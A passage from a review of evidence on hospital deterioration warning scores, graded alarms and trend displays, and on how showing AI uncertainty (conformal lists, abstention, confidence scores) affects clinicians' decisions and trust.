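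Other findings also suggest that trends improve prediction, but they don't isolate the effect of trends much better. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, a review of attempts to improve the score, covers three studies that added trend data, and prediction improved in all three. One of them added only the patient's highest NEWS2 total from the previous 24 hours and found a moderate improvement. That is a simpler way to account for past scores than any filter, and a nurse can read it off the chart. *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality* followed 11,331 ward patients in three centres, but an association with later death does not establish how much a trend adds once the current score is known. In *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma*, Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues (2026) updated a risk estimate throughout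 each patient's care and outperformed two standard trauma scores by wide margins, but their model also used laboratory results and medications that those scores leave out.

The best way to summarize past readings may also depend on how often staff or machines take them. *Association of Continuously Measured Vital Signs With Respiratory Insufficiency* reports that, in COVID-19 patients on continuous monitoring, the average was strongly associated with respiratory failure and the slope was less informative. Continuous readings rise and fall whenever a patient gets up or moves about. More elaborate methods can fail. Wan and colleagues grouped intensive care patients by the shape of their hourly scores, using an algorithm that matches similar patterns even when their timing differs. The F-measure, which combines positive predictive value with the share of events caught, fell from 0.25 to 0.06.

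Better use of past data cannot make up for missing inputs. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective study of 4,581 patients for whom staff had called a rapid response team. Eight bedside observations, including cold skin, laboured breathing, jaundice and slow return of colour to a pressed fingertip, predicted death within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.704 for the original NEWS. The comparison somewhat favours the bedside observations, because Sebat and colleagues tested their model on the same patients they had fitted it to, and these patients were already very ill. They suspect that trends in vital signs will not be enough to detect early deterioration reliably, even with continuous monitoring and machine learning, but they did not test trends. If they are right, an agent would gain more from a nurse's note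 that a patient's hands are cold than from a better filter for the patient's blood pressure readings.

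## Graded warnings and trend displays: detection theory and laboratory experiments

Even with good inputs, a risk score never perfectly separates patients who will deteriorate from those who won't, so any threshold involves a trade-off between missed deteriorations and false alarms. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off mathematically, distinguishing how well someone can tell the two groups apart from how readily they act. A display that prompts nurses to call for help sooner may only have made them readier to act, and an experiment that records only the time of the call can't show whether they also became better at identifying patients who will deteriorate.

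### Where to put the threshold

Suppose patients deteriorate in 20 of a ward's 1,000 patient-shifts. The ward uses a warning score with a threshold that has a sensitivity of 80% (the share of deteriorations that get a warning) and a specificity of 90% (the share of uneventful shifts that get none). The score flags 16 deteriorations and 98 uneventful shifts, so 14% of its 114 warnings are correct.

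That is not a bad score. Detection theorists measure how well a score separates two groups with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of deteriorations flagged) − z(share of uneventful shifts flagged)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. A score no better than chance has a d′ of 0, and this one has a d′ of 2.1. Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", which can be confusing because hospitals use that word in the sense given above. If 300 of the 1,000 shifts included a deterioration, 77% of the warnings from the same score at the same threshold would be correct. This matters when reading laboratory studies, because experimenters can't wait all day for a rare event and usually include one in 30% to 50% of trials.

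Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. The best place for it depends on what the errors cost. Suppose a hospital counts a missed deterioration as K times as bad as a needless check. Checking a patient whose risk is p avoids an expected loss of p × K and wastes, on average, 1 − p. The check is worthwhile when

p > 1 / (K + 1)

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a patient who just crosses the threshold in the example has a risk of about 3%. The threshold therefore suits a hospital that considers a miss about 30 times as bad as a needless check. This calculation assumes that a check always prevents the harm. If the doctor comes late or cannot help, a check does less good and the threshold should be higher. This is one reason why, as *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* points out, the effect of a warning system may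 depend on the whole response and not on accuracy alone.

### What a second threshold adds

The same score can also have a stricter threshold, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. Its d′ is again about 2.1, as expected for two thresholds on one score. Patients above the stricter threshold get a red warning, and patients above only the lower one get an amber warning.

| Level | Deteriorations | Uneventful shifts | Share that deteriorate |
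|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Amber | 6 | 78 | 7% |
| No warning | 4 | 882 | 0.5% |

Grading gives staff an order in which to check the warnings. It does not change the totals, which are still 16 deteriorations caught and 98 false alarms. Suppose staff have time to answer only 57 of the 114 warnings. If all the warnings look alike and they pick at random, they will find about 8 deteriorations. If they answer all 30 red warnings and then 27 of the amber ones, they will find about 12.

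Amber warnings take up most of the staff's attention. Staff have to answer 14 amber warnings to find one deterioration, compared with three red ones, so at ten minutes a check, each deterioration found takes 140 minutes of work for amber and 30 for red. Nurses who notice how rarely an amber warning precedes a deterioration may stop answering them, which would leave the ward with a plain alarm that catches 10 of the 20 deteriorations. But an amber patient's 7% risk is more than three times the ward's average, and a hospital that sets K at 30 would want all of those patients checked.

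A continuous display is the extreme case of grading, with as many levels as the screen can show. It doesn't raise d′ either, but it lets a nurse distinguish a patient at 3% from one at 50%, who would both set off the same plain alarm. But the software no longer supplies a threshold, so each nurse has to choose her own, and two nurses looking at the same curve may reasonably act differently.

### Compliance and reliance

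In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when there is no warning. In principle, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance only on the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged cases that are uneventful. In the ward example the negative predictive value is 99.5%, which is less impressive than it sounds because 98% of all shifts are uneventful anyway.

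People don't keep the two responses separate in this way. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel search blurred grids of nine digits for a 3, which was present half the time. Before each grid, the students saw a red cue if the computer had detected a 3 and a green cue if it had not. In two of the four groups, the green cues were right 90% of the time. In one of these groups, the red cues were right 95% of the time, and students relied on the green cues. In the other, the red cues were right only 75% of the time, and the false alarms led students to give the green cues no weight. The accuracy of the green cues made no difference to how students responded to the red ones.

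Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms do more damage than misses. According to Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, false alarms did more damage because they lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. The digit experiment counts against the simple explanation that people notice false alarms but may never learn of misses, since students saw a cue on every trial and found out after each one whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may instead fear missing something more than they fear a false alarm, and so stop relying on the system at any sign that it is faulty.

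The same experiment shows how hard it is to combine one's own judgement with a system's. The students had a d′ of about 1 on their own, and the better cues had a d′ of 3.0. Students who used those cues reached 2.4 at most, so they would have done better to follow the cue without looking at the grids.

A display that shows a trend continuously but never interrupts changes both compliance and reliance. There is no alert to comply with, so a nurse acts only if she happens to look at the curve and finds it worrying. A dependable alarm lets her attend to another patient while it is silent, but with a continuous display she has to keep checking the curve, which takes time from other work.

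Where an alarm would be silent, a graded display shows a low reading, which a nurse may either discount or treat as permission not to worry. The digit experiment suggests that she will discount low readings if the display often shows high concern about patients who turn out to be fine. Medical Economics' *Telling patients their symptoms are 'normal' makes them less likely to seek* (2026) covers 14 online experiments in which lay people read about symptoms such as migraine and dental pain. When the description called the symptoms "normal", readers were less inclined to seek treatment, often because they took the word as a hint that care wasn't warranted. A nurse has better information than these readers had, but a green bar next to a patient who doesn't look right could still discourage her from making the sort of call that nurses make out of worry, before any measurement has changed.

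### Experiments with likelihood alarms

A likelihood alarm indicates how probable an event is, usually in two or three grades. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988. Participants had a tracking task as their main job, and they also judged whether four displayed numbers came from a "signal" or from "no signal". A simulated monitoring system alerted them to the likelihood of a signal. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such displays can improve how people divide their attention and need not add to their workload. The study was exploratory, with only four participants. The graded alerts helped participants judge the numbers only when the tracking was difficult, and they did not improve the tracking.

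Much of the later evidence comes from the Technical University of Berlin. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) varied how often alarms were right. The share of participants who responded to practically every alarm was 8% when half the alarms were right and 90% when nine in ten were. When fewer than about 40% were right, ignoring nearly all of them became much more common. Even the red warnings in the ward example, which are right a third of the time, would fall in that range.

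Another Berlin experiment from 2014 is the most informative test of grading. Sixty people ran a simulated chemical plant. They solved subtraction problems to order supplies, and every eight seconds a new container arrived that might be faulty. Half the participants had an alarm that showed every alert in red. The other half had a graded alarm, which gave the same 68 alerts per 100 containers but showed 16 in red and 52 in amber. The graded alarm's red alerts were right 88% of the time. Participants earned points for correct orders and lost points for repairing a sound container or letting a faulty one through.

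Among participants who had only the alarm to guide them, those with the plain version acted on about two thirds of alerts, while those with the graded version acted on 99% of red alerts and 31% of amber ones. The graded group also made fewer wrong decisions, completed more orders and trusted the system more. They still ignored many alerts, but mostly the less reliable ones.

Other participants could click to see the raw data before deciding, much as a nurse on a ward can go and look at the patient. Those with the plain alarm checked 92% of alerts. Those with the graded alarm checked 92% of amber alerts but only 37% of red ones, and acted on the rest without checking. Both groups made far fewer mistakes than people who couldn't check, with no difference between the two groups. The graded alarm still left people more time for their orders and earned more trust, although trust in it fell over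 the session while trust in the plain alarm rose slightly.

Checking in this experiment took one click and removed all doubt, whereas a nurse on a ward has to walk to the patient and examine them, and may still be unsure. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey report two further studies of how the benefits of graded alerts depend on the mix of alert types and the effort of checking. They treat access to information for checking an alarm as a remedy in its own right for the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms after too many false ones. A hospital might therefore get some of the benefit of grading by making the patient's recent readings easier to reach from the alert.

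#### A plain alarm that beat the graded ones

The Berlin laboratory later compared four systems in the same simulated plant, again with 60 participants, none of whom could check the raw data. All four systems used a score with a d′ of 1.7, and 30% of containers were faulty. Two systems were plain alarms, one with a low threshold, whose alerts were right 43% of the time, and one with a strict threshold, whose alerts were right 69% of the time. The other two were graded alarms with the low threshold, one with two levels of alert and one with three.

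People using the strict plain alarm let the fewest faulty containers through because they acted on every alert, even though the alarm was designed to miss more of them than the others. The alarm with three levels of alert came second and was clearly better than the low-threshold alarm. The two-level alarm was not clearly better, so this experiment did not confirm the earlier benefit. People performed equally well on the orders with all four alarms.

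Of the 14 participants given three levels of alert, ten ignored almost every alert at the lowest level, and half treated the middle level as if it were the highest. They had in effect reduced the system to something like the strict plain alarm. In a 1991 experiment, people who had to classify shapes as friend or foe did better with four or eight levels than with a plain alarm, but their performance didn't differ significantly between four, six and eight levels. A continuous display has many more levels, and neither experiment gives any reason to expect clinicians to act on the finer ones.

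Designers are reluctant to build an alarm that deliberately misses more events. The Berlin researchers argue that medicine may be a special case because a patient's condition usually develops over hours, so a strict alarm would tend to sound later instead of not at all. That is acceptable only if the delay is short enough, and for sepsis a few hours can matter a great deal.

#### No benefit for pilots

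*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found no general benefit from grading alerts, and some harm. Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments in 2007, each with 12 student pilots, who kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a traffic display for aircraft on course to come too close. The plain alert indicated "conflict". The graded alert added a middle level, shown in amber or spoken as "traffic".

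In one experiment, the alerting system missed conflicts as often as it gave false alarms. Pilots detected conflicts equally well with both kinds of alert, but their tracking error was about 7% larger with the graded one. In the other experiment, false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one. Grading again brought no overall benefit, and when tracking was difficult, pilots with graded alerts detected conflicts less accurately and responded more slowly to the visual ones. This is the opposite of the 1988 result, where grading helped only under a heavy load.

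The design of the middle level may explain some of this. Pilots received a middle-level alert when an aircraft would pass at three miles, which counted as a conflict, or at four, which did not. In the experiment with more false alarms, 10 of the 20 middle-level alerts were for conflicts, about the same proportion as among all aircraft. The alerts marked difficult cases, which pilots could see from the display, without raising the probability of a conflict. In the ward example, amber does raise the probability, from 2% to 7%.

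In the experiment with the lower alert threshold, which produced more false alarms, pilots distinguished conflicts from safe passes far better than in the other experiment (a d′ of 3.4 compared with 1.9) and tracked about 11% more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better tracking to reliance on the alerts, because pilots who expected few misses did not need to keep checking the traffic display. The researchers could not fully explain why pilots distinguished conflicts so much better, and the two experiments used different pilots.

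This seems to contradict the Berlin result, where the stricter alarm did best, but in both cases the better system's alerts were right about 70% of the time, so people had good reason to act on them. In the ward example, if the scores follow bell curves, a threshold strict enough to be right 70% of the time would catch only about 4 of the 20 deteriorations. Laboratory experiments make events common, so an alarm can be right often enough to be credible and still catch a reasonable share of events. This is seldom possible on a ward. None of these experiments had clinicians as participants or events as rare as one in 50.

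### Displays for clinicians

Hospital displays of deterioration risk have mostly been simpler than the laboratory work might suggest. *Information displays for automated surveillance algorithms of in-hospital patient deterioration* (2023), a scoping review covering simulated and real hospital settings, screened 14,575 articles from 2009 to early 2022 and found 61 distinct displays. Twenty-four were plain text prompts without relevant patient data. Forty-eight used established scores, and 47 were for nurses. Only one of the ten randomised trials in the review reported a significant effect on its primary outcome.

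That count means that an attractive display is weak grounds for expecting better care. It doesn't show that trends are useless, because the review covers displays of every kind and many were bare alerts. Wright, Del Fiol and colleagues reviewed displays for critical care with more encouraging results, and they list better integration and organisation of information among the changes that improved performance. This makes the evidence on trends harder to interpret. A redesigned screen typically gathers scattered readings into one place, arranges them sensibly and adds their history, and any of these changes could explain why clinicians do better.

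Drews and Doig closely combined these features in a display for intensive care nurses. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes a screen that plots eight hours of heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure as lines, with a grey band for the normal range and the current values beside them. A separate graphic shows the patient as a point, with heart rate on one axis and blood pressure on the other. A nurse can therefore see a falling pressure and a rising pulse, which together might suggest bleeding, as a single movement of the point, without having to remember two sets of numbers. Three experienced intensive care nurses evaluated each version during development.

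To find out what the eight-hour lines contribute, an experimenter would have to show one group of nurses the complete screen and another the same screen without the lines, then score both groups' conclusions about the same simulated patients. Some patients should be stable but have erratic readings, because otherwise a nurse who called for help every time a line moved would get full marks.

Asking clinicians which screen they prefer is no substitute for measuring how they perform with it. When researchers tested alarm designs on operators in scenarios of varying complexity, the designs had only modest effects on performance because the operators compensated by changing how they gathered information. Their ratings of the designs varied more than their performance did. Clinicians also sometimes resist complete redesigns, according to the review of patient monitors.

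### When noise looks like a trend

Trend displays add another kind of false alarm, because chance variation can look like a trend. If three successive readings of a stable patient's pulse differ only by chance, they are equally likely to fall in any of six orders, one of which is a steady rise. So the pulse will appear to worsen twice in a row one time in six.

NEWS2 uses five numerical vital signs. If they vary independently, the chance that at least one of them worsens twice in a row is 60%, and the chance that at least three do is about 3.5%. On a ward with 24 stable patients, then, an average of nearly one patient at any moment has at least three vital signs that have worsened twice in a row by chance. The woman recovering from a bowel operation had this pattern by 20:00. Her changes were worrying because of their size, particularly the rise in her pulse from 88 to 108. A display that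 showed only arrows would have left out the size of the changes.

These figures are rough. Staff round the values they record, so readings often tie, making steady runs rarer. Vital signs also move together, since fever or pain raises pulse and breathing rate at once, making joint runs more common. But the calculation helps to explain why Churpek and colleagues found a slope through six readings more useful than the change since the previous reading.

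Designers can filter the readings before anyone sees them. Colquhoun, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care*, describe a system that shows scrolling medians of live data to reduce artefacts. Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation reads 95, 94, 82, 95 and 94, where the 82 comes from a loose probe. The median of each run of three readings is 94 throughout. However, a real fall to 82 would also show up one reading late, which may be a matter of seconds on a continuous monitor but is four hours when observations are taken every four hours.

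Smoothing can also make measurement errors look like a real episode. After a loose probe and a misread cuff in the same hour, the pressure in Subaharan and colleagues' smoothing agent peaks at 0.16, then declines to 0.11 and 0.08 over the next two hours of normal readings. A nurse looking at that curve would see a mild episode and a gradual recovery, although the patient had neither. Raw readings would show her a single spike, which she would probably recognise as an error. A smoothed display therefore needs the raw values alongside it.

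### A coloured bar and the point of action

*A Colour-Coded Urgency Bar and Intervention Thresholds in Sequential Health Decisions* (Kolesnikov, 2026) comes close to separating better judgement from earlier action. In the experiment, 277 participants followed illnesses through five stages and chose at each stage between "wait and monitor" and "seek help now", a choice more like one a person makes at home than one a nurse makes on a ward. One illness began with a moderate fever and went on to headache, vomiting, dizziness and a stiff neck. Kolesnikov gave each symptom a weight, and the weights added up to an urgency score that started at 3 and ended between 21 and 25. The weights were chosen for the experiment and have no clinical validity.

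Participants saw the symptoms alone or with one of five additions: the score, a verbal label, a plain bar, a coloured bar or a multimodal format. The colours ran from green through yellow and orange to red. Each illness also had a gradual version and a sudden version, in which more of the symptoms appeared at the second stage.

Only the coloured bar clearly changed what people did, doubling the odds that they would seek help compared with symptoms alone (odds ratio 2.06, 95% confidence interval 1.52 to 2.80). For the fever illness at a score of 8, the estimated chance of seeking help in the fitted model was 30% with symptoms alone and 47% with the coloured bar. The coloured bar also increased the odds in every alternative analysis, though the size of the effect varied (odds ratios from 1.55 to 2.33). The plain bar, the number, the label and the multimodal format (odds ratio 0.99) had no clear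 effect.

Kolesnikov found no clear sign that the coloured bar helped people to distinguish urgent from less urgent stages. If it had, their readiness to seek help should have risen more steeply with the score. The slope was about 5% steeper per point, with an interval from 7% shallower to 18% steeper. In terms of detection theory, the bar lowered people's threshold for seeking help and left their ability to discriminate about the same. People with the coloured bar acted as if the illness were about two points further along, a figure obtained by dividing the effect of the bar by the effect of one point of urgency.

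The speed of onset made no clear difference either. At the same urgency score, people were about as likely to seek help whether the symptoms had developed gradually or suddenly (odds ratio 0.92, interval 0.77 to 1.11). They seem to have responded to how bad the symptoms were rather than how they had developed. A concern signal is supposed to convey how a condition has developed, and this result suggests that people may not act on that information without some help or training.

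The scores in this experiment did not come from real patients, so no participant's decision could be right or wrong. Acting two points earlier might save lives, or it might lead to many unnecessary clinic visits for colds. In the ward example, nurses who start answering amber warnings as well as red ones find six more deteriorations but make 78 more needless checks.

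## Experiments on showing uncertainty, and what it does to clinicians' trust

A display of a patient's risk can also show how much evidence supports the estimate. A system can give a calibrated probability, put a range around it, list the diagnoses it can't exclude, or decline to answer. These mean different things, and a clinician who misreads one may be worse off than with no display.

### The range around a 30% risk

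Two patients can have the same calibrated 30% risk of sepsis based on very different evidence. The range around that estimate might be 25% to 35% for a patient with a full set of blood results, and 5% to 60% for one with little more than a pulse and a temperature on record.

Suppose the hospital counts a missed case of sepsis as four times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics. By the rule used earlier for bedside checks, treatment is then worthwhile when the risk is above 20%. A doctor who had to decide now would treat both patients, because the best estimate for each is 30%. If she can wait for a blood test, the ranges matter. No result is likely to bring the first patient's risk below 20%, so testing wouldn't change that decision. It could change the decision for the second patient, whose risk might be far below 20%.

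Suppose a test would show that 60 of 110 patients like the second one have a 5% risk and the other 50 have a 60% risk, which still averages 30%. A doctor who treats all 110 gives 77 of them antibiotics they don't need. If she tests first, she treats only 50, of whom 20 don't need it, and misses 3 cases among the rest. If each miss counts as four needless courses, the harm falls from the equivalent of 77 needless courses to 32. She should therefore test first unless the test's cost and delay outweigh that gain. They may in sepsis, and *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, warns against delaying treatment for a test when sepsis is already likely enough.

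Uncertainty can come from missing knowledge (epistemic) or from chance in how an illness develops (aleatoric). Ordering a test can only reduce the epistemic kind, and a single percentage doesn't show clinicians which kind they face. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed clinicians about what an AI system should show when it hands them an uncertain case. In the aleatoric scenario, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the system to abstain. In the epistemic scenario, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted the system to abstain.

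### Lists with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers that should include the correct one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual method, which works with any model that gives a probability to each diagnosis.

If a hospital wants its lists to include the true diagnosis 90% of the time, it can set aside 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records it did not use to train the model. For each patient, it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave the true diagnosis. It sorts the scores and finds the 90th smallest, say 0.85. A new patient's list then includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a breathless man a 60% probability of pneumonia, 25% of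 heart failure and 10% of a clot in the lung, his list includes pneumonia and heart failure but not the clot.

The guarantee is:

probability that the list includes the true diagnosis ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate the hospital accepts, in this case 10%. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, his score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. That 90% holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces longer lists. It stops holding when the patient population changes, for example when a new infection spreads or the hospital opens a cancer unit.

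Hullman and colleagues point out that applied researchers sometimes mistakenly call these lists "personalized", because the 90% is an average. If one patient in ten were unusual, lists that included the right diagnosis for 97% of straightforward patients and 27% of unusual ones would meet the target. The average also depends on which past patients the hospital happened to use. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky draw can leave a hospital with poor coverage. With 99 past patients, a hospital's actual coverage would usually be between 83% and 95%.

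Rare events are a bigger problem for ward monitoring. If 2% of patients deteriorate, a system that lists only "will not deteriorate" for every patient is right 98% of the time, above a 90% target. A useful system would have to reach the target among the patients who do deteriorate, and many hospitals have few such cases to calibrate on. According to *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026), researchers have rarely used conformal prediction in risk models based on tables of clinical data.

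Conformal lists can help people who are not clinicians. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), participants in three tasks answered more accurately with conformal lists, which get longer when the model is less certain, than with fixed-length lists that included the right answer just as often. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) found that the advantage depended on the setting, and that long lists took more mental effort. A list's length may also mislead. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the lists reliably included the true cell type but often added types that experts thought unlikely.

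### Declining to answer

A system can also withhold its answer when it is too uncertain. This makes sense if clinicians do better than the system on those cases. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* gives some evidence that they do, from chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. The model was uncertain about 20.8% of the images. On those, physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model 59.6%. On the 5.6% of images that physicians found uncertain, the model was right 79.4% of the time and the physicians 62.6%. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, but the pattern suggests that physicians would lose little if the system withheld its uncertain answers.

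### SepsisLab

SepsisLab, a prototype for diagnosing sepsis early, combines a forecast, a range and a list of useful tests. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, began by interviewing five doctors and a nurse at one American hospital about the sepsis score in their existing record system. All six had stopped paying attention to the score. One emergency doctor said that its alerts came three to four hours after the staff had made the diagnosis. Another complaint was that a high score gave them no idea what to do next.

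The prototype plots the patient's past risk as a solid line and the forecast for the next four hours as a dashed line, with a grey band for uncertainty. To draw the band, the software fills in the missing laboratory values many times with plausible numbers and recalculates the risk each time. The band is wider when the results differ more. The software then estimates how much each missing test would narrow the band and lists the five most useful. Before ordering a test such as lactate, a doctor can click on it to see in red how the forecast and its band might change.

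This is close to what the patient with a range of 5% to 60% needs, but the published method has two weaknesses. The band reflects only missing values. A patient who has had every test would have almost no band, even if the model had never learned from anyone like her. The rule for requesting more tests also doesn't use the band. It uses entropy, a formula that depends only on the estimated risk *p*:

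entropy = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy for a 30% risk is 0.61, near the maximum of 0.69, whether the range around that risk is 25% to 35% or 5% to 60%. Two patients with these ranges would therefore get the same request for more tests, although only the patient with the wider range needs them.

The model's AUC on past intensive care records was 0.79 with all laboratory results hidden, 0.89 when the software could reveal the 9.6% of results it selected as most useful, and 0.90 with all results shown. This large gain from few tests may come partly from having any laboratory results at all, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare the software's choices with tests picked by a doctor or at random.

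The same six clinicians then tried the prototype in half-hour sessions, thinking aloud as they looked at the records of ten patients, half of whom had sepsis. All of them liked the forecast and the test suggestions, and they felt less like they were competing with the software. One doctor said, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs", which could mean that he found the list useful or that he would order whatever it contained. Another worried about getting too much information at once. The team didn't measure whether anyone diagnosed sepsis earlier or more accurately.

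Zhang and colleagues chose the shaded band partly because earlier work had found that people place high trust in such intervals. They acknowledge that other formats produce more accurate judgements of risk, but they wanted clinicians to compare risks rather than read off exact values. A designer who values accurate judgement more than trust might choose another format.

### Several options or one recommendation

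*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) did measure decisions, in a later sepsis experiment with a different system. The team first checked a model's treatment advice against the records of 6,928 patients. The advice looked better than the original doctors' choices overall, but not for complicated patients, such as those with abnormal results in several organ systems. The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complicated cases and asked how much fluid and blood-pressure medication each patient should get. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

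Each physician saw one type of advice and worked on one case without advice. The last column shows how often the decisions would have been optimal if physicians had always followed the advice.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

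Physicians did not perform significantly better or worse with any type of advice than with none, so the experiment doesn't establish that the system helped. Those who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who were shown which options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less directive advice to protect physicians' own reasoning.

Physicians seem to have used a bad recommendation as a starting point. When the advice was poor, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away from it on the dosing grid, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians, though this difference could be due to chance. When the advice was good, they chose such neighbouring treatments less often than unaided physicians. But the recommendation also increased how often they chose the exact treatment it named, from 8.0% of decisions to 26.8%, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the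 advice was poor. Seven participants wrote that the system had made them think harder about a case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Thinking harder is a plausible explanation, but few comments support it.

Displays may also do little to change decisions that a protocol already makes. The critical care clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* thought AI information was unlikely to change early steps such as starting antibiotics, and would be more useful for choices that vary between doctors, such as how much fluid to give. If so, a display on a ward that uses NEWS2 would influence decisions more at a score of 3 or 4, where the nurse has discretion, than at 7.

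Radiologists also gained little from lists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone, and others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms. A single diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a ranked list of five raised it by 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance. A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2).

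When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists shown the ranked list still gave that choice as their diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Radiologists shown a single diagnosis did so in 25% to 31% of cases, and those shown step-by-step reasoning in 30%. The list seems to have made the model's first choice more persuasive, although it was meant to keep alternatives open. These lists always had five entries and no coverage guarantee, so the result isn't direct evidence against conformal prediction.

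Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three forms were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, though this also removed the cases where reasoning had the most room to help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations did not improve accuracy. Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% once they saw the system's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence had risen, but they would have done much better by always accepting the system's answers, which they knew were right about 76% of the time.

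### Confidence scores and wrong advice

A confidence score should make clinicians more careful when the system is unsure. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The system was right about 81% of the time. When it showed a confidence score below 90%, the clinicians trusted its answer slightly less, agreed with it less and took longer than when it showed no score. Scores of 90% or more had no clear effect on trust or agreement, although the paper's abstract reports a substantial rise in trust.

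The paper also concludes that high confidence led to overreliance and so to lower accuracy, but its figures are inconsistent. It reports a statistically significant fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points at high confidence (p = 0.020) and a non-significant fall of 8.7 points at low confidence (p = 0.675). If the two p-values were swapped by mistake, the figures are consistent, and the significant fall came at low confidence, where the images were probably harder. The clinicians also saw every stage in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

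Showing uncertainty does not always stop experts from accepting wrong predictions, because the uncertainty score can also be wrong. In a small study of blood cell images in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw an uncertainty score with each prediction and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which gave experts a reason to accept them.

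Wrong advice does harm in larger experiments too. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in JAMA in which 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their baseline accuracy was 73%. A standard model raised it by about 3 percentage points, a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment from the same year in which researchers told 27 radiologists that suggestions came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten images. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In a more recent experiment on autism, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the system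 suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not, and their confidence did not follow the system's accuracy.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, gives the standard account of appropriate reliance. Trust should match what a system can do and vary with its performance, so that a clinician trusts it more for the patients it assesses well. People misuse a system when they trust it too much, and neglect a useful one when they trust it too little. An average score on a trust questionnaire can't show whether trust is appropriate, because a high score for a poor system means that people trust it too much.

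*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* measured reliance directly by having dermatologists make a decision, see the system's advice and decide again. When the dermatologists were wrong at first and the system was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 decisions (10.0%). When they were right at first and the system was wrong, they kept the right answer in 487 of 569 decisions (85.6%).

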